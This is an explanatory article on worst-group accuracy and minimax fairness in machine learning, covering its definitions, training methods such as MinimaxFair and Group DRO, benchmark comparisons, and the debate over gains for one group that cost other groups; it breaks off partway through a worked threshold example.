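# Worst-group accuracy as a fairness criterion, and the dispute over gains for one group that cost others

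## What worst-group accuracy measures and why it was proposed

Worst-group accuracy is a predictive model's lowest accuracy on any group in a test set. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the people or cases into groups and calculates the share of correct predictions in each. If a model is right for 99% of men and 80% of women, its worst-group accuracy is 80%, whether women make up 50% or 5% of the test set.

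Machine learning researchers use worst-group accuracy as a fairness criterion, judging the model with the highest score to be the fairest of those available. They do so because a model with high average accuracy can still fail often for one group. Critics object that the score ignores accuracy for every group above the lowest. The criterion can therefore favor a model that slightly raises the lowest accuracy but greatly reduces accuracy for other groups, and people disagree about whether a rule that allows this should be called fair.

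### Definitions

A group is a set of people or cases that an evaluator scores separately. Suppose a test set holds $n$ cases, of which $n_k$ belong to group $k$, and no case belongs to two groups. For a model $h$, the accuracy on group $k$ is

$$\text{acc}_k(h) = \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } k}{n_k}.$$

Average accuracy is the share of all $n$ cases that the model gets right. It equals the sum of the group accuracies, each multiplied by the group's share of the test set, $n_k/n$, so large groups count for more. Worst-group accuracy drops the shares and takes the minimum:

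$$\text{WGA}(h) = \min_k \text{acc}_k(h).$$

A group's error is one minus its accuracy, so the group with the lowest accuracy has the highest error, and $\text{WGA}(h) = 1 - \max_k \text{err}_k(h)$. Maximizing worst-group accuracy is therefore equivalent to minimizing the highest group error. Minimax fairness, as stated in *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021), is the rule that the fairest model is the one that minimizes the highest group error. The equivalence holds when error means the fraction of wrong answers. Training usually uses a "loss", a smoother penalty that also depends on the model's confidence, and the model with the lowest worst-group loss need not have the highest worst-group accuracy.

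Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, fits a model to minimise average error without regard to groups. The resulting model can do badly on a minority group because each group counts towards the average in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 1% of cases can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the model is wrong about every member.

### Four models, three groups

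Suppose 1,000 people fall into groups of 600, 300 and 100, and a developer can choose among four hypothetical models:

| Model | Largest group (600) | Middle group (300) | Smallest group (100) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 90% | 70% | 91.0% | 70% | 90 |
| Q | 93% | 88% | 76% | 89.8% | 76% | 102 |
| R | 84% | 80% | 77% | 82.1% | 77% | 179 |
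| S | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76.0% | 76% | 240 |

A developer who chooses by average accuracy will pick P. It makes 30 errors in each group, 90 in total, so its error rate is 30% in the smallest group, which has only 100 members. A developer who chooses by worst-group accuracy will pick R. One who chooses by parity, the rule that a chosen rate (here, accuracy) should be equal across groups, will pick S. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls this version of parity Equal Accuracy or Accuracy Parity, and warns that accuracy alone can mislead as a fairness metric. Two groups with equal accuracy may still suffer different kinds of error.

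### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known real case of an average hiding a group comes from facial analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as female or male. Two existing sets of test faces turned out to be 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the definitive labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin type, and the researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker". The services, as they stood in April and May 2017, had these accuracies:

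| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned people | Women | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 65.3% | 99.7% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Nothing in the first column would have warned a buyer of that. The breakdown by sex alone or by skin alone would have given a warning, though too mild a one: IBM's service was right about 77.6% of darker-skinned people and 79.7% of women, but only 65.3% of people who were both. (The paper labels its accuracy figure "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of "female" verdicts that are correct. The published numbers fit together only if the figure is the plain share of each group's faces that the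 service got right.)

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the count on the South African portraits alone, which had comparable resolution and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The services still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men.

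Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the companies' updated products on the same portraits. The disparities had shrunk, and overall error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. So accuracy for the worst-served group can improve without lowering overall accuracy. But Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, against overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

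More recent results are mixed. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces from two versions of an image generator. InsightFace and DeepFace did worst on Black women, classifying between 32.5% and 58.5% correctly, while FairFace stayed at 95.5% or above for women of every race. Artificial faces are a weaker test than real ones because the images themselves may cause some of the errors. General-purpose models do better on real faces. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then an older model, identified 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men correctly. With 120 faces per group, that gap is six faces. On the harder task of judging whether two photographs show the same person, the same model averaged 90.0% but scored 80.1% for Asian women.

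### Two ways to draw the groups

Elobaid's figure for Asian women and the Gender Shades figure for darker-skinned women describe groups defined in different ways. In the photo-matching test, the groups depend on race and sex, and the correct answer ("same person" or "different people") varies within each group. In Gender Shades, the service has to identify sex, so every darker-skinned woman has the same correct label. Her group therefore combines an attribute, skin type, with a label.

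Work on demographic fairness commonly defines groups by an attribute alone. Work on robustness, meaning a model's ability to handle unusual cases, usually defines them by combining the attribute with the correct label. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used combined groups on two image datasets that have since become standard tests. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. A model can classify most of these images correctly by using the background, but it will then fail on the exceptions. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits to be classified as showing blond or dark hair, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3%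 on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and 41.1%.

The CelebA result shows that the model fails blond men, not men as a whole. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 men are blond, and that a model calls every man dark-haired. Its accuracy is 98% for all men and zero for blond men, and either figure can be reported as worst-group accuracy, depending on how the evaluator drew the groups.

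In a yes/no task, worst-group accuracy measures different things depending on whether groups are defined by attribute and label or by attribute alone. If all members of a group share the correct answer "yes", accuracy on that group is the true positive rate, the share of positives that the model correctly flags. If they share the answer "no", accuracy is one minus the false positive rate, the share of negatives that the model wrongly flags. When groups are defined by attribute alone, accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, in proportions that depend on how common each label is in the group. More generally, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Change is Hard* that worst-group accuracy as robustness researchers use it is essentially the lowest rate at which a model recovers the correct label, given the attribute. They add that with groups defined by attribute alone, maximizing worst-group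 accuracy is identical to minimax fairness.

How a measure weights the true positive rate and the true negative rate can change how a method is judged. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a technique that adjusts a model's output after training lowered worst-group accuracy across intersecting demographic groups by 13.3 percentage points. The drop was 3.2 points when measured with balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates.

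Work on demographic fairness sometimes deliberately defines groups by both attribute and label. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) identifies the worst-served group separately for patients with and without the disease. Among patients with the disease, it is the group to which the model gives the lowest average probability of illness, and among those without it, the group with the highest. Missed diagnoses and false alarms are different harms, and they may affect different patients.

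Splitting a group can lower worst-group accuracy but cannot raise it, because at least one of the parts has an accuracy no higher than the whole group's. Accuracy estimates for small groups are also noisy. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) divides 10,318 photographs by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. In a group of nine, one mistake lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) proposes a steadier score for such cases, based on the three worst groups instead of the single worst. A worst-group figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the groups and their sizes.

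### Where the criterion came from

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) defined unfairness as "representation disparity", meaning high overall accuracy but low accuracy for a minority. They proposed keeping the highest group loss low instead of the average loss, treating accuracy as a good to distribute, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls.

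They also made a practical argument: people whom a service fails tend to stop using it, and then they no longer supply the data that might improve it. In one simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each, and users leave in proportion to the errors they meet. At first a single classifier serves both groups well. Then, by chance, one group has slightly less data, so the next round of training fits that group slightly worse and more of its members leave. This continues until hardly any remain after 500 rounds.

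The researchers also tried the idea on a text autocomplete system with tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Training against the worst case raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority. This evidence is modest because the participants were online workers retyping tweets from one corpus or the other, and the researchers simulated the movement of users over time from survey answers. They also warned against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because it works without information about who belongs to which group, and the "minority" it protects may not be the one that has suffered discrimination.

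A year later Sagawa and colleagues studied the case where the group of every training example is known, and trained models to minimize the highest group loss. Their setting gives the criterion a second justification, which does not depend on theories of justice. A model's average accuracy can change when the mix of groups changes. Model P scores 91.0% on a population that splits 60/30/10, but would score 85.0% if the three groups were equal in number. For any mix, the average error is a weighted mean of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the worst group's error, and it reaches that level when the population consists entirely of that group. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, no change in the mix can push average accuracy below worst-group accuracy.

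*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) brought the idea into the debate over parity. Groups can differ in irreducible error, the error that remains under the best possible prediction from the available inputs. When they do, a developer may be able to equalise error only by making the model worse for the group that is easier to predict. Minimax fairness never requires this. If some model has the same error, $g$, in every group, then every group has an error of $g$ or less under the minimax model, because that model minimises the highest group error. Model R, for example, is more accurate than S for all three groups.

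Diana and colleagues make the same argument about a system that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. Most or all of the families concerned may be disadvantaged, and raising the error for some of them without benefiting the others redistributes nothing from rich to poor. Making one group worse off without making any other better off is called levelling down, and avoiding it is a large part of the case for minimax fairness over parity.

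### Two complaints

Worst-group accuracy only partly protects against levelling down. It ranks R above S, but it ranks Q and S equal, at 76%, even though S makes 102 more errors than Q in the largest group, 36 more in the middle one, and no fewer in the smallest. The complaint is that the criterion ignores needless losses. To address this, Martinez and colleagues also required a fair model to be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better for one group and at least as good for all the others. S fails this requirement because Q is such an alternative.

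R passes this test because no other model on offer reaches 77% for the smallest group. This leaves worst-group accuracy open to the complaint that it sets no limit on how much other groups may lose for one group's gain. Moving from Q to R removes one error in the smallest group, 23 instead of 24, but adds 54 errors in the largest group and 24 in the middle one, 78 in all. If no other model could remove that one error while adding fewer elsewhere, the 78 errors are a transfer, meaning a loss to some groups that is necessary for another group's gain. R still has a higher worst-group accuracy than Q. So would a model that scored 77% for all three groups, though it would add 129 errors to avoid the same one. Losses in the other groups affect the score only once one of them becomes the new worst group.

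Supporters of minimax fairness know about both problems. Diana and colleagues point out that many minimax models may exist with different overall error, and that slightly loosening the cap on the highest group error can sometimes greatly reduce overall error. In the example, raising the cap from 23% to 24% lets the developer replace R with Q, which cuts overall error from 17.9% to 10.2%. Their version of the rule minimises overall error under a cap the developer sets, but it doesn't specify how high that cap should be.

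## How models are trained to raise the lowest score, and what comparisons found

Developers can rank finished models by worst-group accuracy, but standard training software minimises average error. Most methods for raising the lowest score keep that software and change the average so that errors in badly served groups count more. They differ in how they set the extra weight and in how much the developer must know about who belongs to which group.

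### MinimaxFair: training as a game

Diana and colleagues turned minimax fairness into an algorithm called MinimaxFair. It treats training as a game between two parts of a program. The "regulator" holds a weight for each group, and the "learner" fits models. Each round has two moves:

1. The learner finds the model $h_t$ with the lowest weighted error, $\sum_k w_k \, \text{err}_k(h)$.
2. The regulator raises every group's weight according to the error that the group has just had:

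$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \cdot \exp(\eta \cdot \text{err}_k(h_t)).$$

The weights start at the groups' shares of the data, $n_k/n$, so the first model is the one ordinary training would produce. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Because the increases multiply, a group whose error stays high gains weight exponentially. If one group's error stays 10 percentage points above another's and $\eta$ is 1, the ratio of its weight to the other group's doubles about every seven rounds.

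Two rounds can be worked by hand with the four hypothetical models P, Q, R and S from the previous section. Suppose the learner can choose only among these, and $\eta$ is 6:

| | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weight at the start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Error of P, chosen in round 1 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Weight multiplied by | 1.35 | 1.82 | 6.05 |
| Share of weight after round 1 | 41% | 28% | 31% |
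| Error of Q, chosen in round 2 | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| Weight multiplied by | 1.52 | 2.05 | 4.22 |
| Share of weight after round 2 | 25% | 23% | 52% |

In round 1 the learner picks P, whose weighted error is 9.0%, compared with 10.2% for Q and 17.9% for R. The smallest group's share of the weight then triples. With the new weights, the errors are 14.1% for P, 13.6% for Q and 19.3% for R, so the learner switches to Q.

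If the game continues, the learner keeps choosing Q until the smallest group holds roughly 90% of the weight, then switches to R. The switch comes so late because R lowers that group's error by only one point while raising the others' by nine and eight. The smallest group still has the highest error under R, so its weight keeps growing and the learner keeps choosing R. The algorithm therefore settles on R, despite the 78 extra errors in the other groups.

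MinimaxFair outputs a random mixture of the models from all the rounds, not just the last model, and each new case goes to one of them drawn at random. After the two rounds above, the mixture would use P and Q half the time each, with expected errors of 6%, 11% and 27%. A mixture can have a lower worst-group error than any of the models in it. If one model has errors of 10% and 30% in two groups and another has 30% and 10%, each has a worst-group error of 30%, but choosing between them by coin toss gives both groups an expected error of 20%. The drawback is that two people with identical records can get different answers.

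### The guarantee and what it assumes

With $K$ groups, Diana and colleagues prove that after

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, the mixture's highest group error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any mixture of the available models could reach. For three groups and a tolerance of five percentage points, that is 220 rounds. A tolerance of one point takes about 5,500. Extra groups are cheap by comparison: going from three groups to 30 only about triples the number of rounds.

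The proof combines a fact about each player. Write $q_{k,t}$ for group $k$'s share of the weight in round $t$. A standard result about exponential weights is that the regulator does almost as well as if it had put all the weight on the worst group from the start:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \text{err}_k(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_k q_{k,t}\,\text{err}_k(h_t) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}.$$

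The left side is the mixture's highest group error. On the right, the learner has made each round's weighted error as low as possible, so it cannot exceed the weighted error of the best minimax solution. That in turn cannot exceed the solution's own highest group error. The mixture is therefore at most $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$ worse than the best solution, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the number of rounds. (The published proof prints the step size as $8 \ln K/T$, but the bound needs the square root of that. The $\ln K$ is also exact only when the weights start out equal.)

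The argument depends on the learner finding the exact minimum every time. Software can do this for linear regression with squared error, but generally not for classification, where the number of wrong answers jumps as the model changes and no efficient method is known for minimising it. Developers minimise a smoother loss instead, so the guarantee covers worst-group loss but not worst-group accuracy. Diana and colleagues call their algorithm a "principled heuristic" in such cases.

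They report every group's error in their main experiments. One experiment uses linear regression to predict violent crime rates in US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. The highest group mean squared error fell to slightly under 0.02, while overall error gradually rose. Three groups ended with nearly the same error, and white communities with a slightly lower one. These figures are for the training data. On a larger set of internet traffic records, the highest group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on the quarter of records held back for testing. How well a result carries over to new cases depends mainly on the smallest group, since the possible gap between training error and error on new cases shrinks roughly with the square root of a group's size.

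MinimaxFair needs group labels for its training data, but the finished model does not need a person's group as an input. Diana and colleagues point out that this matters in credit and insurance, where using a protected attribute that way can be illegal. The groups may also overlap, so a developer can protect women, Black people and Black women at once.

### Group DRO and the problem of a perfect fit

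Fitting a large neural network from scratch hundreds or thousands of times is impractical. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds and CelebA, fits a similar game into a single training run. After each small batch of examples, it increases the weights of groups with high loss using the same kind of exponential rule, then adjusts the network slightly to lower the weighted loss. The name refers to preparing for the worst possible mix of groups.

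A large network can undermine this method by learning its training examples perfectly. Once it gets every training example right with high confidence, the loss is close to zero in every group, so there is almost nothing left to improve however the groups are weighted. Yet the network may have memorised the few training images of waterbirds on land, in which case it will still fail on new ones.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the same problem with a different method in *OxonFair*, a paper introducing a fairness toolkit. They used the popular toolkit Fairlearn to equalise true positive rates between groups for a decision tree trained on census data. The tree classified all its training data correctly, so the gap in true positive rates was 0% on that data, but it was 8.8% on new data.

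Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with much stronger regularisation than usual. Regularisation is any measure that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as penalising large parameter values or ending training early. The model then still makes some errors on the training data, so the groups with more errors can still be identified.

### Simpler methods, and the group labels they need

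A developer can also set the balance between groups before training. Reweighting gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, the largest group has 3,498 training images and the smallest has 56, so each image in the smallest group counts about 62 times as much as one in the largest. Balanced sampling has a similar effect by drawing equally from every group. Subsampling discards data until every group is the size of the smallest, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 images across the four groups in Waterbirds.

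Retraining only the last layer avoids much of that waste. Most of a neural network turns an image or text into features, and the final layer turns those features into an answer. The developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, freezes the features, and fits the final layer again on balanced data. This works if the network has learned the useful features but relies on the wrong ones, as when it can recognise a bird's shape but mostly goes by the background.

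Another approach, Just Train Twice, does without group labels in training. It trains a model once, gives more weight to the examples that the model got wrong, and trains again. The methods need group labels at different stages:

| Method | Labels needed to train? | Labels normally needed to choose the final model? |
|---|---|---|
| MinimaxFair | Yes | Yes, to compare highest group errors |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes |
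| Reweighting, balanced sampling, subsampling | Yes | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | Only for the balanced data used to refit the last layer | Yes |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes |

Developers train many versions of a model, with different settings and stopping points, and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. If they judge by average accuracy, they can lose the gains from a method designed for the worst group. Yang and colleagues measured this effect on six datasets by comparing several rules for choosing a stopping point with an ideal rule that always found the highest worst-group accuracy. Choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 percentage points below the ideal on average, and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Choosing by accuracy on the worst-predicted label, which requires no group labels, gave a result only 1.8 points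 below the ideal.

### Gains for some kinds of imbalance but not others

Those figures come from SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method, reran the best with three random seeds, and trained over 10,000 models in total. Their main results assume the developer has no group labels, either for training or for choosing the final model. Methods that rely on groups then treat each class label as a group, so these results understate what those methods can do with full information. Group DRO did much better when it had group labels for training.

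Even so, several methods beat ordinary training, which averaged 59.9% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets. Two versions of last-layer retraining averaged 66.2% and 66.1%, group DRO 64.5%, balanced sampling 64.3% and reweighting 63.6%. Just Train Twice averaged only 60.1%. Learning from Failure, a method designed to help neglected groups, did worse than ordinary training, at 52.9%.

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the same version lowered it from 66.4% to 63.8%. Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing four ways in which training data can differ from the cases a model will meet. They also tested separately what happens when the developer balances the data for the final layer and for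 the features:

| Problem in the training data | Example | Change in worst-group accuracy from balancing the final layer | Change from balancing the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds mostly appear over water | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Few patients have the disease | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few patients belong to one ethnic group | 0.0 | +1.1 |
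| Missing attribute | One ethnic group does not appear at all | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The largest gains came where the problem was spurious correlation or class imbalance. Much of the concern about demographic fairness is closer to the third and fourth rows, where some people are rare in the data or absent from it. In the X-ray dataset MIMIC-CXR, where Yang and colleagues list attribute imbalance as the only problem, ordinary training scored 68.6%, Group DRO 67.4% and the better version of last-layer retraining 67.1%. CheXpert, the other X-ray dataset, also has class imbalance, and the same three methods scored 41.7%, 74.7% and 75.8% on it. Starting from a network trained on a larger and more varied collection of images also consistently raised worst-group accuracy, without any special treatment of groups.

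Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to be more accurate on a test set with equal-sized groups. But on some datasets, worst-group accuracy had a strong negative linear relationship with worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any class.

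A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the two groups are the ill and the healthy. One model finds 30 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 20 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 60% for the ill and 97.9% for the healthy, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 60%. A second model finds 45 of the ill but wrongly flags 105 healthy patients. Its accuracy is 90% for the ill and 88.9% for the healthy, so worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 88.9%, but precision falls to 30%. Finding 15 more ill patients with 85 more false alarms might be a good exchange if a flag leads to a cheap follow-up test and a bad one if it leads to surgery, but worst-group accuracy is the same in both cases.

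The main results of SubpopBench give only the lowest group accuracy for each method. They can't show which groups lost accuracy, or how much.

### Patient groups in hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, published results for every group, with 95% confidence intervals. They used records of 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals, and of 21,139 and 30,680 patients from two intensive care databases. The five tasks were to predict death in hospital (one task for each of the three databases), a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. For each task, the researchers grouped patients separately by age, sex, and race and ethnicity.

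One study compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing the final model by its performance on its worst group, and five variants of Group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these alternatives did better than ordinary training overall, for the worst-served group or for any other group.

The exceptions were small in the results for predicting death at Stanford. Pfohl and colleagues measured the models mainly by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.827 overall, with 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. Across age groups, it ranged from 0.73 for the youngest and oldest patients to 0.89 for those aged 30 to 45. Choosing the final model by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by about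 0.007 but did not raise worst-group AUC. Balanced sampling made the predicted risks for Black patients more accurate, cutting their average error from 0.0065 to about 0.003, but did not generally improve the ranking.

Group DRO across age groups comes closest to the trade-off that critics of worst-group accuracy worry about. It slightly improved the predicted risks for patients aged 75 to 90, but worsened both the predicted risks and the ranking for younger patients, by amounts that varied considerably between variants.

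Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the "worst" group can be a poor target because groups with more deaths tended to have a higher loss, almost regardless of how well the model ranked their patients. About 4.1% of the oldest patients died, compared with 0.7% of the youngest, so older patients' outcomes are harder to predict as measured by loss. Training that targets the highest loss may therefore focus on a group whose loss cannot fall much further. One of the five variants corrects for how common the outcome is. It harmed younger patients least, but it did not generally beat ordinary training either.

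The study was limited to large datasets, flexible models and one attribute at a time. Some groups were so small that the researchers might have missed a real improvement. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers who want better predictions for a particular group may have to collect more data, or more informative data, about it.

### Medical images

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, reached a similar conclusion for medical images. They compared 11 training methods, including ordinary training, Group DRO and oversampling of smaller groups, on ten datasets ranging in size from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They trained over 7,000 models and ranked the methods on each dataset by worst-group AUC, by the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, and by overall AUC. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of these measures. The same was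 true when they tested models on images from a different source.

A method may have an effect even if its result is not statistically significant, and an average rank over ten datasets can hide that a method helps on some and harms on others. Zong and colleagues suggest that effects may vary in this way because each method tackles one source of bias, while real medical data can contain several at once. SWAD, which had the best average rank for worst-group AUC, does not take groups into account. It averages many versions of a network from one training run, and it tended to improve results for every group, although it sometimes widened the gap between them.

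How the researchers chose the final model made a clearer difference. They took models from ordinary training and kept the Pareto-efficient one with the highest worst-group AUC, instead of the one with the best overall performance. This significantly improved worst-group AUC without significantly lowering overall AUC. Among three selection rules, its average rank on worst-group AUC was about 1.5, compared with about 2.5 for choosing by overall performance. Pfohl and colleagues had found no such benefit in hospital records, so the rule does not work everywhere, but it is easy to try.

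The main comparisons in MEDFAIR cover the worst group's score, the gap between groups and the overall score. Zong and colleagues also computed error rates for each subgroup, but did not base their main conclusions on them.

### Why ordinary training often does as well

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, proved that ordinary training is already minimax fair on its training data under two conditions. A person's group can be worked out from the inputs, and the type of model is flexible enough to apply a different rule to each group, as a decision tree can if it splits on the group first.

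When a model is flexible enough to use a different rule for each group, training that minimizes average error also gives every group the best result available. Suppose another model served one group better. The trained model could use that model's rule for the group and leave everyone else's predictions unchanged, which would lower its average error. But its average error was already the lowest possible, so no such model can exist. Under these conditions, no group's gain requires another group's loss, and reweighting cannot improve any group's result.

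Singh and colleagues tested this on 36 tabular datasets, using MinimaxFair and five types of model. On new data, they could reject the hypothesis that ordinary training's worst-group accuracy was more than one percentage point below MinimaxFair's. This held for all five types, including simple ones to which the theorem does not apply. The results were weaker for logistic regression and decision trees when they used log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, instead of accuracy. They reported only the worst group's score.

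This tie may be partly due to MinimaxFair performing badly. Its guarantee does not cover classification with neural networks, and some of its networks had much lower worst-group accuracy than networks trained the ordinary way. All the main experiments gave the models each person's group as an input, so the first condition held by design. A preliminary test without that input suggested the same conclusion for random forests and neural networks.

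The theorem does not hold when the groups are defined partly by the correct answer, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. To place someone in a photograph in the group "blond men", a model must first determine that he is blond, which is what it is trained to predict. This helps to reconcile the studies, because many of the large gains in worst-group accuracy come from groups that include the correct answer, while many of the ties come from groups defined by age, sex or race alone.

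Delaney and colleagues make the same distinction in an appendix to *OxonFair*. They cite Singh and colleagues for the claim that minimax methods match ordinary training when models are flexible and groups do not depend on the label. Their own test covers the exception. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on census data about adults, with groups defined by sex and the correct answer. On new data the results were:

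| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| OxonFair | 80.5% | 84.6% |

The formula printed for the worst-group measure is the one for precision, but the text describes accuracy among people with each correct answer. Minimax training raised the lowest accuracy by 18.3 percentage points and reduced overall accuracy by 2.5 points. OxonFair did slightly better on both measures without retraining the model for fairness. It only changes the threshold, the score above which the model answers "yes", separately for each sex. A lower threshold finds more true positives but also produces more false alarms, so such gains can come largely from trading one type of error for another. Delaney and colleagues report only the lowest and overall accuracy here, so the size of the loss in the other groups is unknown.

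### A 2026 comparison at a fixed threshold

Thresholds may also explain why some medical studies find improvements that others miss. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients within a group and does not depend on any threshold. Two groups can have the same AUC even if one has systematically lower scores. If a hospital applies the same threshold to both, it will miss more illness in the group with lower scores and raise more false alarms in the other.

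To address that problem, *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* adds two penalties to ordinary training. One applies when the lowest-scoring ill patients in the worst-served group score below the highest-scoring healthy patients. The other applies when the highest-scoring healthy patients in the group most prone to false alarms score above the lowest-scoring ill patients. Each penalty uses a smooth approximation that takes account of patients near the extreme, not just the single most extreme one.

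The researchers tested it on 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions, repeating each experiment with six random seeds. They compared it with ordinary training and five other methods, among them Group DRO and Just Train Twice. Their disparity score starts from two ratios: the lowest group's true positive rate divided by the highest group's, and the same for false positive rates. The score is one minus the average of the two, so zero means parity. These are the averages over age, race and sex:

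| Method | Disparity, eye scans | Change in AUC | Disparity, chest X-rays | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| New method | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

In both datasets, Group DRO did better than ordinary training on this score, and the new method did better still. Each of its two penalties helped on its own, but using both helped more. Stronger penalties reduced disparity further but also lowered AUC.

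These results do not contradict MEDFAIR, which compared methods by AUC. They also do not show that the worst-served patients are better off. The researchers state that the gains did not come at other groups' expense, but they publish ratios and overall AUC, not each group's rates. A ratio can improve because the best-served group's rate has fallen. If true positive rates of 60% and 90% become 60% and 70%, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.86, although the model finds no more illness in the first group and misses more in the second.

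## When one group's gain requires another group's loss

Raising the accuracy of the worst-performing group can leave other groups' accuracy intact or lower it substantially, depending on which other models the developer could have built.

Each available model can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each group's error. The Pareto-efficient models form a boundary called the Pareto front. If a model is off the front, the developer can switch to one that helps some group and harms none. Once the model is on the front, any change that helps one group harms at least one other.

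The front depends on the inputs, the training data and the type of model. If the developer can change any of these, a loss that looked unavoidable may be avoidable.

### One cut-off for two groups

Suppose a test gives 1,000 people a score, and the developer answers "yes" for everyone above a cut-off $c$. Group A has 800 members and group B has 200. In each group, half the members are true positives. Scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Positives average 2 in group A and 1 in group B, while negatives average 0 in A and −1 in B. The test separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, but everyone in B scores one point lower. The group errors are

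$$\text{err}_A(c) = \tfrac12\,[1-\Phi(c)] + \tfrac12\,\Phi(c-2), \qquad \text{err}_B(c) = \tfrac12\,[1-\Phi(c+1)] + \tfrac12\,\Phi(c-1),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In each formula, the first term counts false alarms and the second counts missed positives.

| Cut-off | Error in A | Error in B | People wrong in A | People wrong in B | Total |
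|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (best for A) | 15.9% | 26.1% | 127 | 52 | 179 |
| 0.83 (lowest average error) | 16.2% | 23.3% | 130 | 47 | 176 |
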